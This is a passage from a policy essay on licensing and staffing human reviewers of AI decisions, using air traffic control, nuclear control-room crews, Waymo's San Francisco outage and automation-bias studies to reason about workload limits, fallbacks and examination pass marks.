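Whether controllers are short-staffed depends on whether trainees are counted. In September 2025, the number of fully certified controllers was 15 per cent below the new target, but the workforce including everyone in training at a facility was 13 per cent above it. The FAA has now adopted a measure that counts each trainee as a fraction of a controller. This is reasonable where trainees already work some positions alone, but it would not suit AI reviewers if the law barred unlicensed people from approving anything.

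The target is also in dispute. For 2024, it was 12,242 controllers under the FAA's traditional model and 14,633 under a model developed jointly with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). Both models estimate how many controllers must work on a busy day and multiply that number by an "availability factor" to allow for days off, leave, training and other duties. The factor was 1.82 in the traditional model and 2.14 in the joint one.

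Dividing each target by its factor gives about 6,727 controllers in the traditional model and 6,838 in the joint one, a difference of less than 2 per cent. The first figure is rough because the traditional model calculates some facilities' targets differently. Even so, the two models require nearly the same number of people each day, and their targets differ mainly because they allow for different amounts of time away from the work.

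The joint model allows each controller 336 hours a year for training and other duties. The traditional model starts with the 200 hours that controllers actually record and assumes that 72 of them fit into quiet periods, which leaves 128. Past records show how staff spent their time, but they can hide a shortage. If an understaffed office cancels training, its records will show little time spent on it, and a model based on them will underestimate how many people the office needs. A model based on the time the rules allow may overestimate the number, because people may not use all of that time.

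The National Academies preferred the traditional model, though they accepted that it might allow too little time for training and thought the joint model probably allowed too much. They did not have the data to test the accuracy of either. They also found that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA had hired only about two-thirds of the people its own model called for, so the shortage did not prove that the model was wrong. NATCA's *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) calls the traditional model "the root cause of the staffing crisis". The union has an interest in a larger workforce, and the FAA in a smaller gap.

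The 2026 plan uses a factor of 1.87. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that the new target replaces one of 14,633 and that NATCA had no part in developing the plan. The target fell by about 2,000, while hiring plans stayed the same. The FAA argues that better scheduling could raise the time controllers spend directing traffic from four hours a shift to five, which it says would provide enough capacity to meet the target. Some of the current slack may be waste, since local managers still write the schedules by hand. But the controllers who are free when traffic is light may also be the ones who open an extra position when it builds up.

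National totals can also hide local shortages. Since at least 2010, about 30 per cent of facilities have been more than 10 per cent below their staffing targets, and about 30 per cent have been more than 10 per cent above. Certified controllers who move typically requalify in about a year and a half, much faster than newcomers qualify, but few move to where they are most needed. An average of 218 controllers a year left overstaffed facilities, and only 45 of them went to understaffed ones. A shared reserve of AI reviewers would need to give its members a good reason to move as well as the right to.

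A regulator for AI reviewers should set and publish the availability factor itself, because a deployer could otherwise reduce its required staff by assuming that training takes no time. The regulator could also test the staffing target with seeded errors, a better method than the National Academies had. If reviewers catch fewer of these errors in offices that just meet the target than in offices well above it, the target is probably too low.

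### Volume, peaks and limits on workload

The utility needs two people on duty however few proposals arrive. In a benefits office, the number of reviewers depends on the number of cases:

reviewing hours a day = approvals a day × minutes per approval ÷ 60

Reviewing 1,000 proposals at six minutes each takes 100 hours. If that many arrive every day of the year and each reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for review, the office needs 31 reviewers before adding any reserve. At eight minutes per proposal, it needs 41.

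If the law allows an AI system to settle some cases alone, only the rest need human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule for sending doubtful cases to a clinician. Two of the systems were 72.8 and 72.5 per cent accurate on their own. To reach a target of 76 per cent, the first needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the second 29.6 per cent.

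With 1,000 six-minute cases a day, that is the difference between about twelve reviewers and nine. Before deciding how many reviewers to hire, a deployer should therefore test how well the system identifies its own doubtful cases. The study's target still allows nearly one wrong answer in four, which would be far too many for decisions about people's rent.

The number of reviewers needed also depends on when proposals arrive. If 400 of the day's 1,000 proposals arrive within two hours, clearing them as they come takes 20 reviewers at once, although the average over 24 hours is only about four. A benefits office can let most cases wait until the afternoon, provided that payments continue in the meantime, but a gas utility may have only minutes to review a proposal. Both of the controllers' staffing models plan for a day at about the 90th percentile, so roughly one day in ten is busier. An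 AI deployer could start with the same target, but it would still need a plan for those busier days.

When more cases arrive than expected, the easiest response is to spend less time on each. Workload limits prevent this. Air traffic controllers may direct traffic for no more than two hours at a stretch, and part of the FAA's traditional model limits their average time directing traffic over a year to five hours a shift. The second limit has added about 500 controllers to the national target, or roughly 4 per cent. Employers usually cover shortages with overtime, and controllers' overtime rose from 1.7 per cent of hours in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2025. The FAA says that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout and drives people to leave, which makes the shortage worse.

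For AI reviewers, the regulator should limit the number of decisions as well as hours, because a deployer could keep to an hours limit and still double the number of cases per hour. At five hours a day and six minutes a case, the limit would be 50 decisions a day, or 250 a week. The benefits reviewers in earlier examples handled 400 a week, which at six minutes each fills 40 hours with no breaks. Under the limit, the agency would need eight reviewers for every five it has.

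Such a limit would also give a precise meaning to rules like the one in California's amended SB 1011, which required enough staff for meaningful review. An inspector could divide approvals by the number of licensed reviewers on duty to see whether the deployer had enough.

### If every agent asks for approval

AI agents could require far more approvals than a benefits office handles. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, day and night. The table shows how many reviewers it would need at 1,200 hours each, excluding reserve staff.

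| Requests from each agent | Time per approval | Reviewers on duty at once | Licensed reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 6 minutes | 3,000 | 21,900 |
| One an hour | 30 seconds | 250 | 1,825 |
| One a day | 6 minutes | 125 | 913 |

The reviewer total in the first row is about twice the number of fully certified air traffic controllers in the United States. If 15 per cent of reviewers left each year and 60 per cent of trainees passed, the company would have to start nearly 5,500 trainees a year to maintain that total, more than twice as many as the FAA planned to hire nationwide in fiscal 2026.

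Cutting the time per review to 30 seconds makes the number of reviewers manageable, but a reviewer could do little in that time except read a summary that the agent may have written. Asking for approval less often is more promising. A person could approve an agent's plan and spending limit once a day, and software could block anything outside them. This works only if the limits are simple enough to enforce without human judgement, and if a reviewer can recognise a bad plan before seeing its results.

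The company could instead use an automated filter to decide which requests a person sees. If the filter sent one in every hundred hourly requests to a reviewer, 219 reviewers would be enough at six minutes per request. But nobody would read the other 99, so the company would also have to plant errors in the requests and measure how many the filter missed.

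## What to do when no licensed reviewer is available

Even a deployer with a good reserve will sometimes have nobody licensed to approve a decision. Suppose the benefits agency's only reviewer on duty on a Friday evening falls ill with 200 proposals in the queue. If the licensing law has no rule for this, the team leader has to choose between stopping the service and letting an unlicensed colleague approve the proposals. Letting the colleague approve them is easier, and by Monday nobody may remember who did it. The law should therefore list acceptable fallbacks, and the deployer should choose one for each type of decision before using the system.

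### Waiting, stopping and restricting the system

Delay is safe when the person affected loses nothing by waiting. A proposal to suspend housing benefit can wait for days as long as payments continue, but a new claim from a family with no income cannot. Delay also creates a backlog. If an office receives 1,000 proposals a day and can review 1,100, three days without reviewers leave 3,000 waiting, which take another 30 days to clear. The agency could clear the backlog sooner by discarding the oldest proposals to suspend payments, which would cost taxpayers some money but would not harm claimants.

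Stopping the system is safe only if something adequate replaces it. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system ranks emergency patients by urgency and a licensed nurse approves each ranking. If the nurse goes home ill at 2 a.m. and the hospital switches the system off, doctors may see patients in order of arrival, and a patient with sepsis may wait behind one with a sprained ankle. Leaving the system on without a reviewer is also dangerous, because it may rank the patient with sepsis too low.

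The other nurses could rank patients by hand if they have kept in practice. If they can't, the hospital could let the AI system move patients up the queue but never down. Patients who weren't moved up would then wait longer, so a nurse would still have to check on those who had waited longest.

Restricting a system to actions that staff can undo is often better than switching it off. For example, the benefits system could keep clearing claims for payment up to the weekly cap suggested earlier. Asking a claimant for documents, however, can cause harm if payments stop automatically when the claimant misses the deadline. Staff can undo an error only if someone finds it in time. A gas utility could let its AI system adjust pipeline pressure within a narrow band overnight, but only if an alarm would wake someone who could reverse a bad change.

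### Borrowing a check or a reviewer

A second check can stand in for the missing reviewer if it would catch the same errors. A second AI model may not catch them, for the reasons given earlier, but a phone call to the claimant's employer could reveal that a tax record was late. The examiner should test the substitute beforehand with seeded errors and hold it to the same standard as reviewers.

A shared reserve can take over part of a job at short notice. This has happened in air traffic control, though that is only an analogy for AI review. During the US government shutdown in October 2025, the control tower at Burbank Airport in California had no controllers from 4:15 to 10 p.m. one Monday. Rand (2025), in *Burbank Airport air traffic control tower goes unmanned for hours*, reports that a regional radar facility in San Diego ran operations remotely.

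The radar facility did not fully replace the tower. AVweb's *Burbank Tower Unstaffed Amid Shutdown* reports that pilots had to use the procedures for airports without a tower, and WHYY's *The government shutdown is snarling air travel* gives an average ground delay of two and a half hours. An AI deployer that borrows reviewers should likewise expect them to work more slowly than its own staff and reduce the number of proposals accordingly.

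### Temporary licences

None of the licensing proposals described earlier includes a temporary licence. Nuclear regulation is somewhat flexible in emergencies, but the rules below do not let an unlicensed person take the controls. Utility Dive reported that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC allowed companies running reactors to apply for temporary exemptions from limits on working hours. The exemptions kept qualified people at work longer, at the risk of tiring them.

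The NRC can also temporarily choose not to enforce a plant's operating limits. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors* covers cases where strict compliance would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions, but NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. A site with no licensed person therefore has nobody who can authorise such a departure, which is another reason to settle the fallback in advance.

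A temporary licence for AI reviewers would be reasonably safe for people who have already shown most of the necessary skill, such as a trainee who has passed the practical examination and is waiting for a background check, or a reviewer endorsed for the same system at another agency. Former reviewers could also qualify, but if they had to work under supervision first, as returning reactor operators do, they could not help an office with no licensed supervisor left.

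The authority should issue temporary licences itself, for perhaps 30 days, and a fully licensed reviewer should recheck the holder's approvals afterwards. A deployer that could renew these licences indefinitely would have little reason to train anyone properly. The public register should therefore show how many each deployer has used, so that readers can tell a chronic shortage from a series of emergencies.

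### Flagging more cases when the checker fails

When reviewers are available but the automated checker they depend on has failed, they can compensate by holding back any case that looks even slightly doubtful. Gan and Gan calculate the effect for the simulated organisations described earlier. In the most exposed one, which has the strongest checker, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent raises the detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

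The reviewers have become more cautious but no better at telling faulty decisions from sound ones, so their d′ is still about 0.86. The table applies the simulated rates to 1,000 decisions, 50 of them faulty.

| Usual checker | False-alarm rate | Faulty decisions caught, out of 50 | Sound decisions held, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 5% | 11 | 48 |
| Strongest | 20% | 25 | 190 |
| Middle | 5% | 25 | 48 |
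| Middle | 20% | 39 | 190 |

With either checker, reviewers hold about ten more sound decisions for each extra error they catch. If every held case later needs a 30-minute investigation, the 157 extra cases in the most exposed organisation take about 78 hours, or nearly two working weeks for one person. The extra holds are probably worthwhile for suspensions of benefit, because the claimant keeps receiving money during the delay, but they would not be for new claims, where 142 more families would wait for money they were owed.

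Extra caution cannot fully replace skill. To catch 90 per cent of errors, reviewers in the most exposed organisation would have to flag about two-thirds of the sound decisions, and those in the middle one about 36 per cent. Gan and Gan treat suspending the service as the extreme case, in which reviewers hold everything. Their figures assume that planning to rely on extra caution does not affect staff skill, but an organisation that expected to rely on it might spend even less on training.

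### Minimum crews in reactor control rooms

American law sets a minimum crew for nuclear reactors, and the approach would suit AI systems even though the work is very different. The rule dates from 1983 and followed the Three Mile Island accident, according to NRC background on it. The table in the eCFR requires two senior operators and two operators on every shift at a site with one running reactor. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. When the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling, the minimum falls to one of each. Temporary deviations must follow criteria in the plant's technical specifications.

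The most useful feature is that the minimum depends on what the reactor is doing. An AI deployer could work the other way round, with the number of reviewers on duty determining what the system may do. For the benefits agency, with illustrative numbers, the rule might be:

| Licensed reviewers on duty | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Ten or more | Make all its usual proposals |
| One to nine | Clear payments up to a weekly cap, and propose at most 50 suspensions a day for each reviewer |
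| None | Clear payments up to the cap, while caseworkers decide urgent new claims without it |

Having enough licensed staff in the building does not ensure that enough of them are at their posts. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven occasions between 1992 and 1994 when control rooms fell below minimum staffing, for periods ranging from a few seconds to 22 minutes. At the Hope Creek plant, two senior staff left through different doors, each thinking the other was staying. At Shearon Harris, both operators walked out for about four minutes, leaving a senior operator with three unlicensed trainees.

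These were mostly failures of communication and attention, and the notice reports no accident from any of them. The NRC still took enforcement action in some cases, against individual operators as well as plants. Some plants put clips or bands on security cards to remind operators not to leave. An AI deployer has a more reliable method, since its software can check the public register and refuse an approval from anyone without an active licence, which would also have stopped the unlicensed colleague on Friday evening.

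### A shortage of people

A shortage of reviewers and a surge in cases both produce a queue, but they need different remedies. Suppose ten reviewers can clear 100 cases an hour and 90 arrive. If three reviewers leave, the queue grows by 20 cases an hour, and two replacements would stop the growth. If all ten stay but arriving cases double to 180, the queue grows by 80 an hour, and the office needs eight more reviewers at once. The departures would trigger a minimum staffing rule, but the surge would not because the number of reviewers stays the same.

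The shutdown that emptied the Burbank tower caused a shortage of air traffic controllers across the country. Controllers worked without pay from 3 October 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that many stopped coming to work. On 7 November the FAA began to limit traffic. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) cited fatigue, growing delays and safety reports from users of the system. It required airlines to cut daytime domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 per cent immediately, rising to 10 per cent a week later, with a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight over the limit.

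The order also listed services that an understaffed facility could refuse, such as practice approaches and help for parachute flights, so controllers could drop less important work first.

The cuts never reached 10 per cent. The FAA held them at 6 per cent on 12 November as the shutdown ended, later reduced them to 3 per cent (FAA, *Cancellation of Emergency Order*), and lifted them on 17 November. Reports of short-staffed facilities fell from a record 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November (FAA, 2025). The fall came mainly from controllers returning to work, so it does not show how much the cuts improved safety, though they did reduce the load on the controllers who were still working.

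The FAA issued its order five weeks after the pay stopped. A licensing scheme could avoid such a delay by setting the limits beforehand, as the table does for the benefits agency. The limits should also take effect automatically, because the agency would be restricting its own system, rather than other organisations' flights as the FAA was, and would have a strong reason to delay.

### A surge in requests

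On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

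According to Waymo's filing with the California regulator (2026), requests began to run well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary traffic and other causes. In the filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and does not mention missing staff.

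*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked it. Another Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of a simultaneous power cut.

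Complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The stopped cars were still a hazard because they could block an ambulance. At least 63 had to be retrieved manually, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. More staff would have helped, but probably not enough. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars had sent one request at once and 70 workers had spent 30 seconds on each, the last car would have waited about six minutes. Nobody outside the company can calculate the wait for the night itself, and at a city hearing in March Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

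The order of answers matters too. Stanford CIS points out that some cars were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require moving particular cars first. A benefits office should similarly start with claimants with no income rather than the oldest case.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars need confirmation less often. This removes some human checks when conditions are unusual. The change may be justified, since the cars handled most of the dark signals successfully and the confirmation rule dates from the early days of the service. The best evidence would be how often a remote worker told a car not to go, but Waymo did not report that number in either of its accounts of the outage.

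A benefits agency can often handle a surge without removing human review. If a late tax file produces 1,000 proposals to suspend payments, one reviewer can halt the whole category instead of deciding each case. The staffing table also needs a trigger based on waiting time. If any urgent case has waited more than, say, two hours, the system should move to the next level of restriction, however many reviewers are on duty.

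San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans from companies that run driverless cars. Companies would scale the plans to the size of their fleets, rehearse them with city agencies and update them as the fleets grow. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making should address. But the city had trouble reaching the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, six months before the outage, which suggests that leaving the plan to the company was not enough.

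## Evidence on whether licensing would improve oversight

No published study appears to have compared licensed overseers of AI systems with unlicensed ones. None of the laws described earlier creates such a licence, so there is no licensed group to study. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from medicine, the armed forces and experiments with volunteers. It concerns the likely effects of training, examinations and a smaller pool of permitted staff.

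### Training

The most discouraging evidence is a review that Gan and Gan cite, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that training does not prevent automation bias, even in experts, that instructions do not prevent it either, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They also found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

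If that is right, a course that only makes reviewers aware of automation bias will not achieve much, though the EU's AI Act requires only that they be aware of it. But training that fails to prevent the bias may still reduce it, and several newer studies suggest that some groups are much less prone to it than others.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Military training may explain the gap, but so may West Point's selection of its students, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The experiment also measured automation bias only by how often people followed wrong advice, which leaves out the errors people miss because a system gives no alert.

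Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' background reduced automation bias but did not seem to reduce this reluctance to accept correct advice. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. A training course based on the Act could therefore leave out the more common mistake in this experiment. An examination would detect that mistake if it also measured how often candidates rejected correct advice.

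Medical studies show a larger effect, though they are only an analogy for most AI oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

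| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a test without misleading suggestions would hardly have distinguished them. When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped considerably, but even the best group got more than half the mammograms wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, so a real product might produce a different result.

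*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which senior residents had 0.09 times the odds of showing automation bias that junior residents had. If half of the junior residents' decisions were biased, about 8 per cent of the senior residents' decisions would be. The true effect could be much smaller, because the sample was small and the residents all worked from written descriptions instead of images.

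Some of the bias in earlier experiments may come from participants who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, paid by the task, to judge questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and three other studies with suitable experts and tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. These results are encouraging for reviewers who know benefit law, but the experts differed from the online workers in motivation as well as knowledge.

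Working conditions also affect oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A licence would not change how much effort a correction takes. If approving a suspension takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of explanation, a well-trained reviewer still has a reason to approve.

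None of these comparisons assigned training at random, so they cannot show how much a course for reviewers would help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI support when they are also trained in AI. That work concerns diagnostic quality, though, and a doctor could diagnose better on average while still missing the system's errors.

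### Patriot and Aegis crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares training for the US Army's Patriot system with training for the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. Shooting down missiles is a distant analogy for reviewing benefit decisions.

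The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. In 2003 Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. Two of them killed a total of three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. These operators were trained and had the power to refuse, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

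The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a target, and a 1991 manual included a warning that the identification equipment could fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people, even though Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. A reviewer trained only to distrust an AI system could make the same kind of mistake.

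The comparison shows that an organisation can train people towards either error, but not which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates, and counts of disasters are misleading without the number of targets each system handled. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

The report recommends qualification standards for users, but bases this on its study of Tesla drivers. Tesla updated its driver-assistance software without requiring an examination or certificate, and drivers could skip the written summary. The ordinary driving test does not assess whether someone understands such a system, which supports a separate endorsement. But the report contains no evidence that a qualification standard reduced crashes.

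Aviation cases show the limits of qualifications. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after Boeing added flight-control software without explaining it well to pilots. The pilots were highly trained but did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and an examination on the old system could not have prepared them for the new software.

### Examinations and the selection problem

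A licensing authority would probably want to show that people with higher examination scores do better work. Suppose a benefits agency introduces a voluntary certificate, and a year later certified reviewers catch 88 per cent of seeded errors while their colleagues catch 80 per cent. If the certified reviewers were already catching 87 per cent before they studied for it, the certificate improved their work by at most one percentage point.

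Comparisons of doctors' certification scores with their patients' outcomes can't easily isolate the effect of certification. Doctors with high scores may work in better hospitals or treat healthier patients, and those who recertify on time may be more conscientious. For AI reviewers, an agency could randomly choose which offices must use licensed reviewers first, then plant the same errors in the cases every office reviews and compare how many are caught. It would have to count everyone assigned to each group, including those who failed or resigned.

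An examination can also raise standards through selection alone, even if nobody learns anything. In the earlier example of a 100-case test, half the candidates were right 90 per cent of the time and half 80 per cent. Only 8 of the 101 or so who passed came from the weaker half, so average accuracy was 89 per cent among those who passed, compared with 85 per cent among all candidates.

That calculation assumes people perform at work exactly as they do in the examination. Suppose instead that the correlation between the two is 0.3, that accuracy at work follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, and that the top half pass. Average accuracy at work then rises by only about 1.2 points (0.3 × 0.8 × 5), although the authority has still excluded half the candidates.

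### Fewer people allowed to do the work

Economists often complain that licensing keeps people out of an occupation and raises the pay of those already in it, with little improvement in quality. For AI reviewers, a smaller pool could make quality worse. If ten reviewers share 500 proposals a day and each spends five hours reviewing, they have six minutes per proposal, while eight reviewers would have 4.8. Unless the agency hires more people or limits the workload, the lost time could cause more errors than the examination prevents.

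Estimates from occupations that serve the public would be a poor guide to the size of these effects. A homeowner usually cannot judge an electrician's wiring, so a licence gives the customer information they lack. A benefits agency can test its own reviewers, so the case for licensing them is instead that the agency has too little reason to insist on quality. Claimants bear most of the harm from a weak reviewer, but they neither choose nor pay the reviewer.

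The effect on pay could also differ. A shortage of reviewers would normally raise wages, but an endorsement valid at only one agency makes it harder for a reviewer to leave for a better offer. Where the law allows, an employer facing higher wages could send fewer decisions to human reviewers, so even if licensing improved the reviewers, they might see fewer of the system's mistakes.

### Green's objection

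Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policy documents and found little evidence that people can perform the oversight that governments ask of them. He argues that if they cannot, requiring human oversight gives false reassurance and makes it easier for an agency to use a flawed AI system that it should have rejected. Sterz and colleagues, like other critics, note that organisations often introduce AI because people make mistakes, then ask the same people to supervise it.

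A licence could make the reassurance more convincing and, for the same reason, help an agency shift blame onto its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no real ability to prevent harm.

The best reply is that testing reviewers against a standard could expose the problem Green describes. At present, a deployer can say its reviewers are competent without testing them. If 40 experienced caseworkers took an examination on a fraud-scoring system and only three passed, the agency would have strong evidence that people could not oversee that system adequately. Sterz and colleagues give some reason to expect better results, citing studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. But they also report that attempts to improve oversight, including training, have had inconsistent effects.

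This reply works only if the authority is willing to fail nearly everyone. The agency would press for a lower pass mark, particularly if it had already paid for the system. The law should therefore require the authority to publish each system's pass rate and bar the agency from using a system that too few people can oversee.

Even then, an examination would address only part of the objection. A reviewer could score well by correctly applying a rule that treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, because the answer key follows the same rule. The examination would not cover whether the government should treat people who move often as suspects.

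### When the AI does better than the reviewer

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 studies, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a competent person to a good AI system can therefore lower its accuracy. The combinations did not necessarily do worse than people alone, and they may have worked well on some tasks.

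*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, that randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors used the model as a reference and did not approve or reject its decisions, so the trial is only an analogy for oversight.

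The pass mark for a licence should take account of how often the AI is wrong. The reviewer in many earlier examples catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound decisions. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and every rejection reverses the decision. The reviewer corrects 45 errors but introduces 47 or 48 new ones, so total mistakes rise slightly.

A reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

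detection rate × AI error rate > false-alarm rate × (1 − AI error rate)

The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious. If wrongly stopping a family's rent money is ten times as bad as wrongly continuing a payment, the left side of the formula should be multiplied by ten. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors does more good than harm.

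| AI decisions that are wrong | Both mistakes equally bad | Missed error ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 47% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

If the limit on false alarms is fixed at 5 per cent, a reviewer could be very useful for a system that is wrong once in 20 decisions but slightly harmful for one that is wrong once in 200, even when missed errors are weighted more heavily than false alarms. Asking for more evidence instead of reversing the decision would reduce the harm from false alarms. An authority should recalculate the pass mark when a system improves.

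The meta-analysis uses a stricter standard than some oversight needs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human overseers: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the AI than either could alone. Someone who takes over from a broken system only has to do better than no service, while a reviewer who checks every decision should have to show that the checking improves the results.

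### Testing the whole arrangement

Instead of licensing individuals, a regulator could test the AI system, the reviewers and the procedure together. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues used in the study of patient-record audits described earlier, does this in four steps:

1. Each AI system judged all the cases, which had known answers, and stated how confident it was in each judgement.
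2. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold, below which a case would go to a reviewer.
3. They fixed the threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases.
4. The arrangement qualified only if the lower end of its estimated range of accuracy reached the target of 76 per cent.

The overall accuracy is:

share settled by AI × AI accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewer accuracy

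Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 settled 70.4 per cent of cases and got about 83.8 per cent of those right. If reviewers got 90 per cent of the remaining 29.6 per cent right, overall accuracy would be about 86 per cent (0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9).

The researchers assumed the 90 per cent figure and did not test any human reviewers, so their study cannot show that testing the whole arrangement works better than licensing people. But they also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each arrangement would still qualify. The table, based on their results, shows how many of the 16 systems would qualify at different levels of reviewer accuracy.

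| Reviewer accuracy on the cases sent to them | Systems that would qualify |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
| 75% | 5 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 90% | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the systems in the last two rows, qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5 needed reviewers who were right 67.7 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needed 89 per cent. The same person could be good enough to review for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.6 Luna. This supports a separate endorsement and pass mark for each system, even for the same job.

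An examination could measure reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it is 90 per cent. The cases should come from those the AI would send to a person, which are likely to be harder than average. The researchers recommend using a cautious estimate of the measured accuracy. A reviewer who gets 45 of 50 cases right would then count as about 80 per cent accurate instead of 90, and three of the 15 systems would no longer qualify.

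Testing the arrangement only as a whole could miss a bad reviewer. If nine reviewers are right 93 per cent of the time and a tenth is right 60 per cent of the time, their average is still about 90 per cent. The arrangement passes, even though people whose cases go to the tenth reviewer get much worse decisions. Individual examinations would find that reviewer. They would also make staff changes easier to handle, because READY allows evaluators to recalculate the overall result when only the assumption about reviewers changes, although a material change to the AI requires a new test.

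Licensing does nothing about cases that never reach a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5 decided 264 of the 375 test cases without review and got about 43 of them wrong. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9 per cent of cases for review and failed to qualify. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because it made too many errors in the cases it decided itself.
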